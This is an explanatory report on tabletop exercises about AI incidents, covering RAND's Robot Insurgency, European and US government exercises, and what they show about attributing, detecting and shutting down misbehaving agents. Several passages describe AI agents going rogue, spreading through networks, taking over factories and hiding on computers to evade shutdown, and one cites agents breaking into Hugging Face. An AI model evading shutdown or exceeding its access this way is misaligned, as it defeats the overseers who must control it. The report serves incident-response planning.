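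## What have exercises on AI incidents found?

Most published exercises on AI incidents cast players as national leaders. A few involved incident response teams, and none had an on-call analyst read an agent's log. The exercises mainly tested decisions made after someone has noticed a problem, such as whom to blame, how serious it is and what to shut down.

RAND runs the largest series of exercises, "Day After AGI". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. In each two-hour exercise, 10 to 16 players respond to a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. Halfway through, the crisis changes, usually for the worse. Players need no preparation, so RAND can repeat a scenario with many groups. Girven, who works on the series, counted 52 exercises with nine scenarios by autumn 2025, and RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics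 of AGI* now puts the total in the hundreds. One RAND study of loss of control draws on 26 games from June 2025 to February 2026, with settings including European energy and the Korean peninsula.

### Working out who is responsible

RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario is about AI agents that nobody controls. RAND ran it four times, with different players, over two months starting in spring 2025. In the first turn, a cyberattack hits self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems for water and power supplies. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and reports of similar attacks come in from around the world. The players act as senior members of the US National Security Council, who advise the president. They have to decide who was probably behind the attack, how to respond and how to prevent another.

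A week later in the story, the players learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. They do not communicate, and nobody knows their motives.

The players' responses in the first turn depended on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted an international coalition that included China. If they blamed a rogue AI agent, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while seeking its close cooperation.

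Players also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, and suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. A short pause at the logistics firm is the same kind of step.

Attribution was also slow in Societal Warfare, a scenario RAND ran seven times between June 2025 and April 2026. In it, China exploits American anger about AI and job losses, first through disinformation and then through physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players found it hard to tell protest, foreign influence, hacking and sabotage apart, and they struggled to identify the culprit in time to respond usefully.

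The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes an exercise in which participants didn't know whether an incident had occurred. At a symposium in Washington on 8 April 2025, they played US bodies such as the CIA and the State Department, and foreign powers such as China. They received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI company. Later information pointed to foreign interference, weaknesses in infrastructure and a possible Chinese breakthrough in AGI. They had to decide how far to trust the intelligence and what response would be proportionate. The report describes their discussions but not their decisions, so readers can't tell how well they judged the evidence.

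A real case later supported the concern about attribution. OpenAI took more than a week to connect the break-in at Hugging Face to its own agents, and relied on files that Hugging Face could not have searched. A victim may therefore depend on the organisation that runs the agents to find out what happened.

### Deciding whether it is a crisis

Three European exercises began with a less obvious crisis than Robot Insurgency, whose scenario included 26 deaths. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) describe them in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*. RAND Europe, AISI and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, developed the exercises together. They took place in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 senior officials in each country playing cabinet ministers.

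In the exercise, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional advanced AI model, to carry out large-scale cyberattacks. The players' government had publicly backed and funded its developer. In the second turn, a competitor openly released the weights of an equally capable model with few safety constraints, so anyone could download and run it. The government had some influence over FlowGPT's developer, but little over how people used a model they had already downloaded.

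The officials had to decide when a growing number of attacks had stopped being a routine problem for the security agencies and become a national crisis. Without thresholds agreed in advance, they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. Somani and colleagues had found the same gap in AI companies' safety frameworks, so this result does not depend on one scenario.

The officials also had no independent way to assess FlowGPT, so they had to rely on its developer's possibly biased account of the risks. Acting against the company would have meant admitting their own failure and harming a business that the state had promoted. The officials wanted independent technical experts, and saw public funding and procurement as ways to get more information from developers.

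In this scenario, criminals misuse a model, but nobody loses control of an agent. The sessions therefore provide more evidence about how governments classify an emergency than about how anyone would recognise a misbehaving agent.

### Shutting down the right systems

In all four runs of Robot Insurgency, players wanted to shut down infected machines and isolate critical infrastructure from attack, but doubted that the US government could do so. They did not know which systems were most vulnerable or whether anyone could turn off only those. Private companies own most of the systems involved, and some of the robots might come from foreign manufacturers. Some players suggested building physical shutdown switches into machines, because a compromised machine might not respond to a command sent over a network. Players in two runs also worried about how such switches would affect security and civil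 rights.

The players were just as unsure how to attack the agents directly. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which damage electronic equipment over a wide area. They also wanted estimates of the social and economic harm that emergency measures would do. The stopping rule depends on such estimates, and the players had none.

A broad shutdown might also remove useful AI systems. In every run, some players argued that defending against AI-enabled attacks would require AI, and wanted plans for continuing to develop it during a crisis. A participant in a Washington exercise based on AI 2027, a forecast of rapid AI progress written as a story, raised a related concern. By this account, an AI system openly went rogue and the players unplugged servers around the world. But the shutdown took months in the scenario, and by then a highly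 capable AI system was hiding on a few computers. The players largely agreed that it would probably outmanoeuvre them. The participant thought it had not helped that the players had switched off every AI system that might have competed with it.

This account is one person's recollection, and the players predicted the defeat rather than playing it out. Still, both exercises suggest that a plan for stopping agents should specify what has to keep running. At the logistics firm, the button that stops the agents should not also stop the automated monitor that watches them.

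In another exercise, players must decide what to do with a faulty system before anyone understands the fault. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) describes this 60-minute role-play by In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that works with US intelligence agencies. A data scientist finds bias in a tool for detecting deepfakes (convincing fake videos made with AI). The tool has been used to judge whether a video with grave geopolitical consequences is real, so the players cannot trust its verdict, but it is hard to wait for a better one.

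Brennen says that finding out why an AI system failed can take weeks, so organisations should plan, before they put any system into use, how they would contain it in the meantime. Their incident policies should also name who makes decisions and give guidance on whether to keep watching a faulty system or step in. Brennen reports no results from the role-play, so it is more useful as a model for other exercises than as evidence about how people perform.

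In-Q-Tel's 2021 analysis of 169 publicly reported AI incidents found that 95% did not involve an attacker, which supports its emphasis on accidents. The incidents date from 1988 to 2021, before the current generation of agents, but they are still a good reason to rehearse for accidents as well as attacks.

### Exercises for incident teams

On 13 June 2024, the US cybersecurity agency CISA brought together people who would handle an AI security incident for what it called the federal government's first tabletop exercise with the private sector on such incidents. More than 50 AI experts spent four hours at a Microsoft site in Reston, Virginia, working through a cybersecurity incident involving an AI-enabled system. They came from agencies such as the FBI and the NSA and from companies such as Microsoft, OpenAI and IBM, according to CyberScoop (2024). Cybersecurity centres from Australia, Britain,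 Canada and New Zealand observed.

The players mainly had to decide how to respond to an incident that develops in stages, what information to share, and with whom. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes a second exercise that tested a draft playbook for collaboration on such incidents. AI companies took part, along with critical infrastructure organisations that were building AI into their operations. CISA published the playbook in January 2025.

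This sequence is sensible because one exercise helped to show what a plan should contain, and another let people find faults in the plan before they needed it. CISA gives the aims of both exercises but no measure of how the participants performed, so readers cannot tell whether the draft helped them. The playbook deals with cooperation between organisations, so a company still has to decide for itself when a strange run justifies stopping an agent.

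AI companies also hold their own exercises. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* relayed an Axios report that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were preparing for a rogue AI that damages banking, telecommunications, power or water. Their preparations include planning how to educate Congress after a major incident. OpenAI confirmed that its teams discuss a range of possible scenarios but said it does not consider them inevitable. These companies employ many of the people who would have to notice a runaway agent, but they have published no results from the exercises.

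### Did anyone have to detect the problem?

The exercises differ in how the players learned that something was wrong and in what was left for them to work out.

| Exercise | Level tested | How players learned of the problem | What they had to work out |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, Robot Insurgency | National leaders | Briefing on a deadly attack | Who was behind it, until the second turn |
| RAND, Societal Warfare | National leaders | Influence campaign and attacks | Who was behind them |
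| RAND Europe, AISI and Mila | National leaders | Briefing on criminal misuse | Whether it was a national crisis |
| Institute for Security and Technology | National security agencies and foreign powers | Ambiguous intelligence | Whether anyone had lost control of an AI system |
| AI 2027 exercise | International response | AI system went rogue openly | How to contain it |
| CISA, June 2024 | Incident teams and government agencies | Simulated security incident | How to respond and what to share |
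| In-Q-Tel | People responsible for one AI system | A data scientist's discovery | What to do with a biased tool |

The Institute for Security and Technology came closest to testing detection, because its participants had to decide whether unclear evidence pointed to a real incident. But they were given that evidence and didn't have to look for it. None of these exercises asked participants to find a misbehaving agent hidden among thousands of ordinary runs, which the logistics firm's analyst has to look for every day.

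None of the organisers describes a version with a false alarm, so the exercises can't show whether a team would shut down a system that was working properly.

The scenarios also start late in an incident. The first sign of OpenAI's summer incident came two months before the attack on Hugging Face, when an agent wrote a note asking for a missing file. A scenario that opened with that note would require players to decide whether it mattered, a judgement that most of these exercises don't test.

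### Who is in charge, and is there a plan?

In several exercises it was unclear who had authority, usually because the people who first met the problem, those who understood it and those who could act on it worked for different organisations. In Societal Warfare, state and local officials could be the first to face an attack, without clear communication with federal agencies or enough understanding of the systems involved. RAND recommends naming a clear leader for campaigns that cross jurisdictions. In Robot Insurgency, the players advised the president but needed network owners to tell them what the agents were doing and manufacturers to help shut down machines.

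Participants also often complained that plans were missing, although they disagreed about what a plan could achieve. Robot Insurgency players wanted a detailed plan, ready before the crisis, for finding, tracking and shutting down compromised systems. Peter Huang, who took part in the Institute for Security and Technology's exercise, also found "no plan, no manual" for such events, but it seemed impossible to him to write one that covered every threat.

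Both can be right, because a plan can't list every way an AI system might fail, but it can name who may stop a system and whom to call at night. Those details remain useful when the cause is new. In-Q-Tel's containment plan takes this approach because it is meant for the period before anyone knows the cause.

Players also disagreed about what to tell the public. In two runs of Robot Insurgency, some wanted civilians to help, possibly by destroying dangerous machines. Others objected that vigilantes might wreck systems needed to end the crisis. The European officials found that giving specific, practical information to the people most exposed was more useful than broad warnings or silence. Their advice may not settle the American players' disagreement, because a campaign of cyberattacks requires less from the public than a robot uprising.

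### How far did the scenario writers decide the results?

Some of the findings were almost inevitable. RAND gave the players in Robot Insurgency no information in the first turn about who had carried out the attack, so no team could have identified the attacker. The difficulty of attribution was therefore an assumption of the exercise. The players did show that their responses differed sharply depending on whom they blamed, although the organisers had prepared the options they discussed.

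The same applies to the players' pessimism. Many thought an effective response to the rogue agents might be nearly impossible because the agents had spread so far, but the scenario writers had chosen the extent of that spread. The result shows that a government would struggle in that position, but not how likely it is to get there.

RAND's questions also shaped the answers. The series aims to learn which capabilities and plans players want, and note-takers record needs that the discussion only implies as well as those that players state. This method is almost bound to produce a list of things the government lacks, and the items on the list depend on the scenario. Players in Robot Insurgency asked for ways to shut down machines. In Viral Uplift, a scenario about the accidental release of an AI-generated virus, players most wanted better biological surveillance and early warning. RAND ran that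 scenario ten times with 119 participants, so the preference doesn't come from just one group. But it doesn't show whether a government should spend additional money on detecting viruses or on stopping robots.

Attitudes to China show the influence of the scenario most clearly. Once players in Robot Insurgency knew that rogue agents were to blame, every group thought cooperation with China was vital. In Societal Warfare, where China was the attacker, the emphasis was on joint action with allies. The European officials debated whether to share intelligence only with trusted partners or also with possible adversaries. Much of the apparent contradiction between these findings comes from the scenario writers' choice of culprit.

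The choice of players can change an exercise's advice as much as the choice of scenario, because players bring different beliefs. In Two Moonshots, which RAND ran six times, China starts a $200 billion programme to build AGI within a year. A US company then announces that it has reached AGI and asks for government support. All the players saw the same scenario, but those more worried about falling behind China recommended countering its progress or speeding up American development. Those more worried about threats to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China.

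Of the 50 players in Robot Insurgency, 17 were current or former US officials, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The fourth group consisted entirely of current and former officials, while the third had one official and 11 analysts, nine of them junior. RAND chose the analysts for their familiarity with AI, and some of the officials because they had shown an interest in it. These players may take a rogue agent more seriously, and understand it better, than the officials who would handle a real incident.

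*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) shows more directly that a game's premises can decide its outcome. League and Dawson had AI models play two nuclear-armed nations with a long-running border dispute. When they changed the game's objectives, the outcome changed. People may respond to instructions differently from AI models, so the effect may differ in size with human players. But their wider criticism, that wargames usually consist of a few uncontrolled runs, also applies to exercises with human players.

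RAND's repeated runs partly address this problem. If four different groups all ask for a way to shut down particular systems, the request is unlikely to be one forceful player's idea. But repetition cannot correct an assumption that all the groups share. RAND also changed the scenario slightly between runs, so the groups did not face exactly the same test.

A stronger test would compare two versions of the exercise that differ in only one assumption. RAND says that future players may be able to identify an attacker quickly, or may have better-protected infrastructure. If groups that could identify the attacker quickly agreed on a response sooner than groups that couldn't, that would be better evidence that quick identification helps than the players' requests for it. RAND would need to assign players to the two versions at random and run each many times, because groups with different mixes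 of officials and analysts could reach different decisions even under the same assumptions.

Some exercises have a different purpose and need less of this caution. In spring 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, held a full-day exercise on how AI might develop and affect security. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* calls the findings preliminary and presents them as a basis for more detailed planning. An exercise like that can succeed by raising even an unlikely possibility that officials had overlooked.

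### How many organisations practise?

Few organisations appear to practise stopping their AI systems. ISACA, a professional association for people who work in IT audit, security and governance, discusses its 2026 poll in *The AI Security Gap*. Only 12% of respondents said that their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems and tested it regularly, while 38% reported a formal, comprehensive AI policy, up from 28% in 2025. The poll also found that 56% did not know how long it would take to halt an AI system in a security incident.

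The last figure may exaggerate the problem, because an auditor who does not know the answer may have a colleague who does. The 12% probably overstates how many organisations rehearse the decision to stop a system, because an engineer can test a shutdown process without anyone having to weigh a doubtful alert or find out who has the authority to act. The poll also covers AI in general, including tools that only write and summarise text, so it does not show how ready organisations are to stop agents that can spend money or change records.
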